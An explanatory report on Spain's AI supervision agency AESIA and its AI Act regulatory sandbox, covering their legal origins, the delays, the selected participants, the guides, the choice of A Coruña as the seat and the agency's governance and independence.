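# Spain's AI supervision agency AESIA and the AI Act sandbox begun under Carme Artigas

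## The AI Act, Carme Artigas and Spain's decision to start early

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, AESIA, is a state agency based in A Coruña, in north-western Spain. The Spanish government set it up to check AI systems against the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, and to penalise organisations that break the rules. The government approved the agency's statute in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force. In June 2022, it had presented a pilot regulatory sandbox with the European Commission. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which companies develop or test a product under a public authority's guidance, and companies in the pilot would try out the AI Act's requirements while the Act was still a draft. Carme Artigas, then secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, led both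 projects until she left office at the end of 2023, though most of their operation came later, under her successors.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It places stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them serious harm. Most of its obligations apply to high-risk AI systems. Chatbots and similar systems are subject to lighter transparency duties, and their providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds almost no duties for most other software, such as spam filters. During the negotiations, the EU also added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, and made the Commission responsible for enforcing them.

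A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device, or if its use is on the Act's list of uses that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit and several police and court tasks. A system on the list can be exempt if it does only a narrow preparatory task and does not profile people.

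Most of the duties belong to the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. A person must be able to oversee the system, and it has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Before the sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs.

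For most uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The first outside check therefore often comes after the system reaches the market, from the market surveillance authority, a national body that can examine systems and order corrections, withdrawals or penalties. Each member state must have at least one such authority, as well as a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess products where the law requires an outside assessment. Spain's government wants to divide this work among several institutions. Under the AI bill that the cabinet approved in May 2026, existing regulators would keep products such as toys and vehicles, and AESIA would take most of the rest, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026).

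Each member state must also have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The 2024 text set the deadline for August 2026, when most high-risk duties were also due to start before the EU postponed them. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, sandboxes were optional, but national supervisory authorities were already compulsory. Spain was therefore preparing for an expected duty when it created AESIA, but it started the sandbox voluntarily.

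### Artigas and her case for moving first

Artigas, a chemical engineer by training, came from business. In *The Government strengthens the area of digital transformation* (2020), Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation described her as an expert in big data and AI with more than 25 years in technology and telecommunications. She headed the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, which the government created in January 2020 and put in charge of the office responsible for digitalising central government. Much of the State Secretariat's later influence came from European money. An official biography on a website of Spain's Ministry of Education says it managed almost 30% of the Next Generation funds, the EU's post-pandemic aid, that reached Spain, though the figure probably comes from her own office. The same biography lists the Kit Digital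 programme for digitalising small firms, the national digital skills plan and the Startups Law among her initiatives.

Artigas explained the idea of a Spanish pilot to the journalist Marta del Amo in *Spain will be a paradise for 'start-ups'*, an interview that seems to date from 2021. She said that a regulation can be very well written and still have nothing to do with what industry can do. Spain had therefore offered to test the EU's AI rules with companies and find out what worked. She was finalising an agreement with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and was confident of getting the role because "no one else has offered". She also said that Spain needed an independent organisation to audit algorithms and that the government would try to set one up, though she did not yet dare to say how the auditing should work. She wanted scrutiny to depend on risk, and saw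 little reason to inspect an algorithm's inner workings when supplier and customer were both content and nobody was at risk of discrimination.

By 2023 Artigas was arguing more specifically that companies should comply voluntarily in the two years before enforcement, with clear guidelines to help them (Wallace, 2023, *Early AI Act compliance would help businesses make adjusting pain-free*). She thought small firms could then avoid the "painful process" they had gone through with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The comparison gives her argument less support than it appears to, because that law also came with two years' notice, from 2016 to 2018, and many small firms were still unprepared. An early start could therefore make a difference only through the guidance, which in mid-2023 would have had to describe a law whose wording was still under negotiation.

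Start-ups raised the separate problem of cost. In Sifted's *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox* (2023), Nico de Luis of the recruitment start-up Shakers said that financial support would let his company hire someone for the paperwork. Santi Molins said that his company TalentFY, which scores job candidates, had eight people and no lawyers. Both firms work in recruitment, where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, so they are close to the companies the sandbox was for. Justo Hidalgo of Adigital, a technology lobby group, suggested a subsidy and something like a quality badge for participants that proved full compliance. Artigas rejected the subsidy as "discriminatory". She argued that taking part was voluntary and would give companies a competitive advantage, and that those that could not spare people and time should stay out. Her position is coherent, but it fits poorly with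 the organisers' claim that the programme would help small companies in particular.

In the second half of 2023 Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet. Artigas represented the Council in the final negotiations on the AI Act with the European Parliament. Before the last round she said the member states had given her a mandate that was both concrete and broad enough (Table.Media, *Trilogue on the AI Act*, 2023). The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December.

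Eighteen days later the government ended her term through *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado. A decree had established the sandbox, but it had no participants yet. She was also president of AESIA's newly formed Governing Council, which had not yet decided how to choose the agency's director, the Spanish trade news site ESMARTCITY reported that month.

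María Teresa Ledo Turiel succeeded Artigas under *Real Decreto 40/2024, de 9 de enero* (2024) and stayed less than nine months. María González Veracruz followed on 24 September 2024 under *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024). Both decrees appeared in the Boletín Oficial del Estado. González Veracruz had been secretary of state for telecommunications, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced in *María González Veracruz y Antonio Hernando, nuevos secretarios de Estado* (2024). She handed the participants their diplomas at the sandbox's closing event on 12 June 2026, according to the ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

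### The strategy and the recovery money

Artigas could start early because of plans the government was already making in 2020, before the Commission had published a draft law. In December of that year the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, presented a national AI strategy with €600 million of public investment for 2021 to 2023, according to a notice from his office, La Moncloa's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). Five of the strategy's six strands concerned research, skills, data and the use of AI in companies and public administration. The sandbox grew out of the sixth, a framework of values and rights.

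The strategy is part of a wider digital agenda, first called Digital Spain 2025 and later Digital Spain 2026, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The agenda also covers connectivity, cybersecurity and the digitalisation of small firms. It is also the digital part of Spain's recovery plan, a programme of reforms and investments for which the EU pays post-pandemic money in instalments as Spain reaches agreed milestones and targets. The AI strategy is the plan's Component 16, which contains a single measure, Reform 1.

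The Spanish government's *Componente 16 Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* put the measure's cost at €500 million, including nearly €300 million in 2021. The document includes a short passage on sandboxes, in which companies and a regulator would test new AI applications against the existing rules. The drafters were still expecting the Commission's AI proposal in March 2021, so they can hardly have had the AI Act's specific requirements in mind. The idea of using a sandbox to practise complying with that law came later.

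What Spain promised the EU in return was fairly modest on the regulatory side. A draft of the Council's annex from July 2021, which EU Monitor reproduces, contains five dated milestones and targets for Reform 1:

- publish the AI strategy, in 2020
- adopt a Digital Rights Charter, a non-binding document, by the end of 2021
- commit at least €500 million in grants to AI projects by the end of 2023
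- finance at least seven projects on national challenges such as health and energy by early 2026
- complete the grant-funded projects, also by early 2026

None of the five concerns a sandbox. The sandbox appears only in the general description of the reform, where Spain undertook to develop the legislation needed to allow such programmes. Its only deadline is the one for the whole reform, 31 March 2026. On a literal reading, Spain could meet that commitment by passing a decree, even if no company ever tested anything.

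AESIA's link to the plan is even looser, because the 2021 annex contains no supervisory agency. In the preamble to AESIA's statute, which the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023) published that September, the government nevertheless presented the agency's creation as fulfilling the recovery plan, citing Component 16, Reform 1. The same month, it revised its description of the component. The earlier version had given an advisory council, an ethics observatory and a data office as examples of the planned reforms. The revision, the Government of Spain's *Componente 16 Estrategia nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), added the agency, raised the budget to €540 million and extended the spending to 2026.

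The recovery plan therefore explains the funding better than the timing, since it did not require Spain to test the AI Act before the Act existed. The Council presidency is a more likely reason for the hurry, because the government chose that six-month term for publishing the results.

The reform has since shrunk. In July 2026 Spain asked the EU to amend 96 measures in its recovery plan, citing lack of demand for 11 of them, including the AI strategy. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 13 July 2021* (2026) also lists the strategy among the measures Spain was cutting back. The decision does not specify which part of the strategy lacked demand, so the cut is not evidence about the sandbox in particular.

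### The Brussels launch

Spain and the Commission presented the pilot on 27 June 2022 at the Commission's headquarters in Brussels, under the title "Bringing the AI Regulation Forward". Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, and Nadia Calviño, Spain's first vice-president, opened the day by video link, according to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their director for digital standards, Cinzia Missiroli, sat on a panel about small companies with the MEP Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. A Czech ministry official and the head of an association of small digital firms were also on the panel. The State Secretariat presented the project for Spain, according to ESMARTCITY (2022).

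The plan was to work out what the draft law's requirements would mean in practice, including conformity assessment and monitoring after sale. Participating providers would document how they had met each obligation, and the organisers would use this experience to write guidelines for other companies. They also promised inspection and follow-up methods for national supervisors, which would have been useful to the agency Spain was planning. The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) gives a budget of about €4.3 million over roughly three years, from the recovery funds for Component 16. That is less than 1% of the component's €500 million.

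Tests would begin in October 2022. The results would come out during the Spanish presidency, in the second half of 2023, and the Commission and all member states could use them to prepare for applying the Act. Other member states could follow the pilot or join it, cooperating through a Commission expert group. The Commission thought the pilot might grow into a pan-European sandbox.

The sandbox fell behind schedule. The government published its legal basis, *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023), in the Boletín Oficial del Estado more than a year after the tests should have begun and seven weeks before the presidency ended. The call for participants dates from 20 December 2024, according to *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), a presentation for applicants by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. The sandbox started in April 2025, thirty months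 late and eight months after the final text of the AI Act entered into force. The ministry's press release, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), still described it as the first in the EU.

The main events in order:

- January 2020: Carme Artigas becomes secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.
- 2 December 2020: Pedro Sánchez presents the national AI strategy.
- April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
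- 13 July 2021: The Council approves Spain's recovery plan.
- 27 June 2022: Spain and the Commission present the sandbox pilot in Brussels.
- 22 August 2023: The Spanish government approves AESIA's statute.
- 8 November 2023: The government approves the sandbox decree.
- 9 December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act.
- 27 December 2023: The government ends Artigas's term.
- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
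- 24 September 2024: María González Veracruz becomes secretary of state.
- 20 December 2024: The government calls for sandbox participants.
- April 2025: The sandbox starts.
- 26 May 2026: The cabinet approves the AI bill.
- 12 June 2026: The sandbox closes.

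## How the sandbox worked and what it produced

Companies in the sandbox agreed to follow rules that did not bind them yet. The State Secretariat helped them comply and checked the results. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, called the sandbox "sui generis" in its *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023). Sandboxes usually help regulators decide what rules to write, or free companies from some existing ones, but this one did neither.

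Royal Decree 817/2023, a regulation that the Spanish government approved itself and that ranks below a law passed by parliament, set the terms of the sandbox. It used the Council's November 2022 draft of the AI Act as its reference, though the State Secretariat was to update the technical documents if negotiations changed the text in important ways. The decree would expire after 36 months, in November 2026, or earlier if the AI Act became applicable in Spain. The second limit was ambiguous, because the Act's bans applied from February 2025 and most of its other rules only from August 2026 or later. The State Secretariat admitted participants in April 2025, so it evidently did not think the decree had expired in February.

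### One system's route through the sandbox

InfoJobs, a Spanish job site, has a system called How You Match, which compares applicants' CVs with a vacancy's requirements and ranks the applicants. Adevinta Jobs, the company behind the site, entered the system in the sandbox as its provider.

Article 5 of the decree required providers to be resident in Spain, have a permanent establishment there, or belong to a group with a representative based in Spain. The system had to be mature enough to go on the market by the end of the programme. The decree excluded military systems and most of the practices the AI Act was going to ban. A deployer, which the decree called a "user", could join only with its provider, so an employer that recruits through InfoJobs could not have applied alone.

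Applicants had twenty working days from the publication of the call, until 30 January 2025, to submit a technical report and a declaration that they complied with data protection law. Under Article 8, the State Secretariat then scored each system on criteria such as innovation, social or business impact, transparency, maturity and fit with Spain's Digital Rights Charter. Small firms and start-ups gained credit for their size, and the selection had to cover a variety of high-risk uses.

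How You Match received 77.08 points, the best score in employment. The Ministry for Digital Transformation put it on the provisional list of 3 April 2025, in its *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria para el acceso al entorno controlado* (2025), and gave applicants ten working days to object. Two rejected applicants objected without success. The final list followed on 24 April in the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The decree allowed sixty working days after the call to reach a final decision, but the State Secretariat took some weeks longer.

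The ministry announced nothing further about How You Match and did not name the systems that finished the sandbox. This account of the remaining steps is therefore based on what the decree required of InfoJobs, and the company's experience may have differed.

InfoJobs first had to agree an implementation plan with the State Secretariat, which determined the requirements the company would work on. The possible requirements, listed in Article 11, largely match the provider's duties under the AI Act, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They also include instructions for use, enough transparency for users to interpret the results and a design that avoids discriminatory bias.

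For a ranking tool, for example, this means that a recruiter must be able to understand and supervise the order in which candidates appear. The State Secretariat could provide draft guides and individual advice, and was to hold monthly meetings with the participants. After implementing the requirements, InfoJobs also had to report how they had affected the gender gap.

InfoJobs would next assess itself under Article 13, checking its system, quality management and documentation, and then submit the papers. If the State Secretariat was satisfied, it would invite the company to present and defend its assessment. If not, the State Secretariat could demand specific tests, and InfoJobs had three months to correct the problems or, if it still fell short, had to leave the sandbox.

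Article 14 then required a plan for monitoring the system after sale, using data from users. If the product was already on the market, the provider could limit the monitoring to one or several users. At the end, InfoJobs would submit a final report and receive a certificate of participation with an assessment of its results.

Under Article 17, a participating company remained liable throughout the programme for harm caused by a breach of the rules or by its own fault, negligence or intent. Article 25 let the State Secretariat end a company's participation early, for instance if a serious incident occurred, an unforeseen risk appeared or the company withheld information. The Secretariat had to hear the company and decide within fifteen working days, and it owed no compensation.

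Formally, the process is largely a check of documents, but in practice it included some technical testing. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), participants went through simulated conformity assessments and tested robustness, demographic bias and error rates. AESIA gave no results for any system.

### Who took part

The State Secretariat received 44 applications and admitted 12 systems. It chose the two best in each sector, where two qualified, and added a diagnostic system for variety. The scores below come from the final resolution, and the descriptions from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

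| Sector | Provider | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's credit from bank transactions | 77.00 |
| Essential services | Galician technology research centre | Processes transcripts of emergency calls | 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' age at vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds | 72.13 |
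| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on InfoJobs | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in transport | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in electricity distribution | 71.08 |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers questions about operating instructions | 63.33 |
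| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated calls | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic disease | 60.45 |

Shakers, the start-up that had asked for financial support in 2023, was admitted with the lowest score of the twelve because there were few strong applicants in employment. The Galician health service's tool for searching medical records scored 67.47, higher than four of the admitted systems, but was left out because two other medical products scored higher still.

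The final resolution lists 29 rejections. Eight systems passed the evaluation but were not among the two best in their sector, eleven missed a minimum score, and one came from a provider that already had a place. The other nine did not qualify as high-risk. (The two lists add up to 41 applications. The other three may have lapsed, since the decree treats an incomplete application as withdrawn if the applicant does not correct it.)

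The nine systems in that last group did not meet the decree's definition of high risk, which the State Secretariat still applied eight months after the final AI Act had entered into force. The older definition could explain the rejection of SMOWL, which supervises online exams, though the resolution gives no detailed reasons. The final Act's high-risk list includes software that detects cheating in tests, whereas the decree's education category covers only admissions and the assessment of learning.

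None of the twelve selected systems came from education, policing, migration or justice, four of the eight areas on the decree's high-risk list. Providers applied in education, migration and justice, but none was selected. The sandbox therefore produced no direct experience of some of the uses in which the state has most power over individuals. The decree was also open to general-purpose systems and foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products, but all twelve participants entered with high-risk systems. The closest the sandbox came to testing a general-purpose model was the Airbus assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini.

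Company sizes are harder to establish. In April 2025 the ministry said that up to 18 small and medium-sized firms and 6 start-ups would take part, including a French entity. At the closing event in June 2026 it gave the same numbers for the 44 applications (*El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Those numbers add up to 24 firms, which is more than the twelve single-provider systems would involve and fewer than the 44 applications, so neither statement gives a reliable breakdown. The list includes several small technology companies as well as Airbus and InfoJobs.

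Eleven systems had finished by the time of that event, fourteen months after the start. The ministry did not explain what happened to the twelfth. Companies could withdraw or be expelled under the decree, so the missing diploma does not show that the system failed. In August 2026, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation still described the sandbox as a programme with twelve systems.

### Why it started thirty months late

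Spain had promised that tests would start in October 2022. The government approved the decree thirteen months after that date, called for applications thirteen months later, and took another four months to select participants and begin.

The first delay was partly legal, because the government based the decree on the Startups Law, which dates from 21 December 2022, after the tests should have begun. Consultation on the draft followed in 2023. In May, the consumer federation CECU (2023) complained that the government, almost a year after announcing the project, was citing urgency to leave little time for comments. The CNMC received the draft in July. By November Spain had a caretaker government, which may normally handle only routine business, and the decree's preamble cites the rule that allows exceptions for urgency or the general interest.

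The second delay is harder to justify. The decree took effect the day after publication because, according to its preamble, the government was in a hurry to start the sandbox. Thirteen months then passed without a call. During that time the State Secretariat changed hands twice and the government reorganised the ministry. Waiting for the final AI Act, which appeared only in mid-2024, would have been sensible, since companies would gain little from practising compliance with an outdated draft. But the ministry gave neither reason in its announcements, and the call came four months after the Act entered into force.

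### The guides and the missing report

The sandbox's main product is a set of 16 guides, which Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced on 11 December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act, and thirteen explain technical requirements such as risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity. AESIA counts a checklist tool as the sixteenth. The guides are not binding and do not replace or add to the law. They are a stopgap until European standards are ready, and AESIA planned to revise them after the EU had amended the Act.

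It is unclear how far the participants shaped the guides. Under the decree, the State Secretariat was to give companies preliminary guides, collect their suggestions and publish improved versions. AESIA says the guides result from the sandbox's "work, learning and experience", but neither it nor the ministry described any change prompted by a participant's experience. Confidentiality may partly explain this, because the decree allowed the State Secretariat to use company information only in anonymous form unless the company agreed.

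The guides came out eight months into the programme and six months before its end, so they could draw on only part of the exercise unless AESIA revised them later. Two weeks before their release, the research centre Tecnalia was still announcing that one of its specialists would take part, in *Our colleague, Óscar Lage will participate in Spain's first AI Sandbox* (2025). The guides may well be useful to companies, but much of their content could probably have been written without the sandbox, on which the ministry says it spent about €4.3 million.

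The decree also required the State Secretariat to publish a report with conclusions, good practices and recommendations, but it appears not to have done so by December 2026. The ministry mentioned no such report when it closed the sandbox, and AESIA mentioned only guides and new sandboxes in its plans for the next phase. This is a serious gap because the report could have shown which requirements were hard to meet, how much compliance cost and how often companies needed the three-month correction period. Other governments and companies would have wanted this information, and the guides are a poor substitute for it.

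### What participants gained

Article 4 of the decree ruled out any payment to participants, in money or in kind. They received training and advice, but no exemption from other laws. A medical device still had to pass its usual assessment, and a facial recognition system still had to comply with data protection law. The self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox. The ministry was inconsistent on this point. One version of its closing press release describes the last phase as verifying compliance with the AI Act, while another refers only to supporting compliance, which fits the decree better.

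The AI Act offers companies more in the sandboxes it requires member states to set up. Under Article 57, authorities cannot fine a provider for breaching the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them took part in the supervision. The provider also receives an exit report, which market surveillance authorities must take into account favourably. Like the Spanish decree, Article 57 leaves the provider liable for damage to others.

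Spain's participants had no protection from AI Act fines, but this mattered little because the high-risk duties did not yet apply during the programme. Data protection law posed a greater risk, especially for the two biometric systems. The sandbox's documents could also have been more valuable to companies if supervisors had been required to take them into account later. According to a legal commentary on LexBlog, AESIA would run the compulsory national sandbox as a separate programme under the 2026 AI bill.

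The CNMC nevertheless thought that participation gave companies a competitive advantage, since they would have products ready for the new rules sooner. It inferred this from companies' willingness to bear the cost of taking part. It found that cost hard to estimate, but cited the Commission's figure of €6,000 to €7,000 for making an average AI system comply with the proposed Act, with wide variation. To limit the distortion of competition, it wanted enough places for all or most interested companies. The sandbox had only twelve places for 44 applications, although publishing the guides reduced the disadvantage for other companies.

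### What the critics changed

The most important change between the draft and the final decree was to the end date. The draft that the CNMC reviewed would have lapsed when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before the State Secretariat had called for participants. The CNMC warned that projects could end abruptly. The final decree runs until the Act applies.

The government also added a definition of foundation models, dropped the preference for public bodies and removed an exclusion for scientific research systems, all in line with the CNMC's comments. It kept the residence requirement, which the CNMC considered poorly justified, and the limit of one system per provider. Herta Security lost a place for a second biometric product because of that limit.

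CECU had less success on the points that mattered most to it. It objected that the Council's draft contained no assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights, and asked Spain to test one anyway. The final decree does not require one, although the final AI Act requires one from public bodies and some other deployers. CECU also wanted participants to bear the burden of proof or strict liability, because a person harmed by an opaque system would struggle to prove negligence. The government kept liability based on fault. It set no deadline for publishing the guides and gave consumer groups no formal role. It did add life and health insurance to the high-risk list and allow the expert advisers to help improve the guides, after CECU had pointed out that both were missing.

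The data protection agency, AEPD, also reported on the draft. The decree's preamble mentions the report but does not describe its advice, so it does not show whether the detailed data protection clauses in the final text came from the agency.

### Was it Europe's first AI sandbox?

The ministry has repeatedly called the programme the first AI sandbox in the EU, and the headline of its closing announcement called it the first in Europe. Both claims need qualification. Norway's data protection authority opened a sandbox for AI projects in 2021, and its French counterpart, the CNIL, selected projects on AI in public services for its own sandbox in 2023. Both sandboxes dealt mainly with data protection. In *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*, the law firm Pinsent Masons more narrowly called Spain's programme the first sandbox linked to the AI Act. That description fairly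 fits the 2023 decree, but companies did not begin work under it until 2025.

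## How AESIA was created, seated and governed

While preparing the sandbox, the State Secretariat was also setting up AESIA, the agency that would enforce the AI Act in Spain. Creating it required two laws and a royal decree, which took twenty months, and its staff moved into an office about eighteen months after that.

### Two laws and a decree

Parliament first mentioned the agency in the budget law for 2022, passed in December 2021. The law authorised the government to prepare a bill creating AESIA as a state agency, a public body with its own legal personality, assets and management. Spanish law requires an act of parliament to create such a body, and that act came a year later with the Startups Law of 21 December 2022. The government also based the sandbox on this law. AESIA dates its creation to the Startups Law in its *Normativa de aplicación*, a list of the rules that govern it.

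AESIA still needed a statute defining its tasks, governing bodies, staff and finances. The government approved one in *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), which attached the agency to the ministry in charge of digital policy, through the State Secretariat.

The cabinet had fast-tracked the decree on 13 June 2023. According to the preamble, Spain wanted to be ready for the duties the AI Act would impose. But EU negotiators had not yet agreed on the Act, so no European deadline was close. The budget law had called on the government to advance the agency's creation during 2022, a domestic deadline that had already passed.

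### How A Coruña won the seat

By then AESIA already had a seat. In March 2022 the government had issued Royal Decree 209/2022, which introduced a competition to decide where state bodies would be based, as part of its policy of moving institutions out to the regions. AESIA was the first body to go through it. The cabinet opened the contest in September 2022, before the agency legally existed, as the decree allowed.

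The government then declared this procedure urgent as well and halved the deadlines. *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022) gives reasons including the budget law's timetable, the winning city's need to prepare, and a clause in the draft AI Act that gave member states three months to choose a supervisor. An assessment report attached to the order gives more mundane reasons: AESIA had attracted attention as the first case, and the government was going to treat the competition for the Spanish Space Agency as urgent too.

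Fourteen places applied on time to host AESIA. Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès applied late and blamed technical problems. The advisory commission in charge of the procedure admitted them, bringing the total to sixteen, because the government's IT service could not rule out a fault on its website.

The State Secretariat assessed the bids on 21 criteria worth up to 87 points:

- 48 points for the locality, including its universities, AI companies and transport links
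- 18 points for the commitments and supporting documents in the bid
- 12 points for general aims such as territorial cohesion, unemployment and depopulation
- 9 points for the building and its equipment

Candidates had to offer a building of at least 400 square metres. The scoring gave little weight to need, although the policy was meant to spread state institutions more evenly across the country. Unemployment and depopulation together could earn up to six points, fewer than transport links alone.

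A Coruña, Alicante and Granada reached the top category, which started at 69.6 points. On 5 December 2022 the commission recommended A Coruña, unanimously according to ESMARTCITY (2022), and the cabinet agreed the same day. The unanimity carries less weight because the commission consisted of nine ministers and a secretary of state, so the cabinet was mostly taking advice from its own members.

A Coruña offered a building of 1,961 square metres, almost five times the minimum. Its university taught a degree in AI, and 103 technology companies in the metropolitan area worked with AI. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, in *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022), counted 92 companies and other organisations involved in the bid. The city also promised relocating staff help with housing, childcare and medical costs, including up to €2,200 per family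 for dental care.

The bid also had weaknesses. Unemployment in A Coruña was 10.9%, below the national rate of 12.67%, so the commission marked the city lower than some rivals on that criterion. The evidence on depopulation covered Galicia as a whole, and much of it concerned rural areas. The commission was supposed to assess three commitments, one of which was to pay the costs of setting up the seat. The city did not make that commitment, but still received an "excellent" grade for its commitments.

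### The dispute over the scores

Four days after the decision, a citizen asked the Ministry of Territorial Policy for each city's score. The ministry referred him to the commission's published opinion, in which it rated A Coruña in words such as "optimal" and "very positive". The state transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, dismissed his complaint in August 2023 (*Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG*). It found that the ministry had answered in time and that he had not objected to the answer. It did not examine whether the opinion contained the scores he wanted.

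An unsigned spreadsheet on the local news site El Independiente de Granada appears to convert the published grades into points, giving A Coruña 83.6, Alicante 83.5 and Granada 79. These totals are unofficial, and a lead of 0.1 means little when it depends on turning adjectives into numbers. For example, the official scale gave a city no points for a commitment its bid did not mention, but the spreadsheet takes only 0.2 points off A Coruña for the missing financial commitment, which was worth three. Deducting all three would leave A Coruña with 80.8 points, behind Alicante unless a stricter reading also lowered Alicante's score. The published grades therefore support A Coruña as one of three strong candidates, but they hardly show that it was the best.

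Granada's city council and its university both went to the Supreme Court to challenge the cabinet's choice of A Coruña, as the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023) announced in March 2023. The court refused a request from the city council because it saw no risk of an irreversible situation, which suggests that the council had asked it to suspend the decision. About a year after the cabinet's choice, the court issued a judgment that Granada's mayor called "unfair", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*, so the city had evidently lost. The provincial council and the Andalusian government continued to call the choice "partisan". The cabinet had given the Space Agency to Seville, also in Andalusia, on the day it chose A Coruña, which may have made a second award to the region less likely.

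### What the agency is for and who runs it

Article 4 of the statute makes AESIA responsible for supervising AI systems, and for inspections and penalties where EU law provides for them. It must also advise and train public bodies and companies. The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their powers over medicines and medical devices, and the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over working conditions.

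Article 10 of AESIA's statute lists twelve tasks, with supervision eleventh. Most of the others involve promotion, such as encouraging sandboxes, supporting energy-efficient AI, creating a voluntary certification scheme, spreading knowledge and stimulating the market. Some of this made sense in 2023, when there was no AI Act to enforce and the government expected the agency to begin with voluntary quality seals. But the statute gives both roles to the same department, which is responsible for supervision and also designs the certification scheme and proposes annual prizes for organisations that earn the seal.

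The statute divides the agency's management as follows:

| Post or body | Who serves | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| President | The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI | Nobody separately, as the post comes with the job |
| Governing Council | The president, the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and an AI expert | The digital minister appoints the members other than the president |
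| Control committee | Three council members who do not manage the agency | The council, on the president's proposal |
| Director | A person with suitable qualifications and experience, particularly in AI | The council, on the president's proposal |
| Secretary general and heads of the two technical subdirectorates | Senior managers who report to the director | The council, on the director's proposal |

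The Governing Council approves the annual accounts and the draft budget, oversees the agency's work and can dismiss the director on the president's proposal. The control committee reviews the accounts and checks whether the agency is meeting its objectives. The director runs the agency from day to day.

One of AESIA's two technical subdirectorates handles sandboxes and assesses AI in public administration. The other covers certification, supervision, social trends and training. The general secretariat handles staff, money and legal affairs.

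### Is AESIA independent?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". In Article 8 of AESIA's statute, Spain promises the agency "technical independence", based on its staff's expertise and professional ethics, and full autonomy in carrying out its functions.

The rules on appointments make that promise hard to rely on. The president and the four officials from the digital ministry hold five of the Governing Council's nine votes, enough to pass any decision without the other members. Article 23 makes the director answerable to the president and sets no fixed term that would protect a director who displeased the government. Article 24 requires the director to follow the ministry's guidelines. The State Secretariat also promotes the use of AI in Spain and manages public money for that purpose, so its head presides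 over an agency that may have to penalise companies the State Secretariat has supported. AESIA also assesses AI systems used by public bodies, including some in the ministries with seats on its council.

Spain could have given AESIA a more independent legal form. The data protection agency and the transparency council are independent administrative authorities, a category for regulators that need to be separate from the government. AESIA is a state agency, and its *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) justifies this form mainly on the grounds that it allows more agile and flexible management.

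The arrangement can reasonably be defended on legal grounds. The AI Act does not forbid an authority from belonging to a ministry, and in many EU countries ministries or bodies under them supervise ordinary products. EU data protection law is much stricter, demanding "complete independence" and barring authorities from taking instructions from anyone. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required only objectivity and impartiality, so Spain designed the agency for a weaker requirement than the one that eventually applied. The statute also requires the control committee to check that the agency acts impartially and independently, although the president proposes the committee's members.

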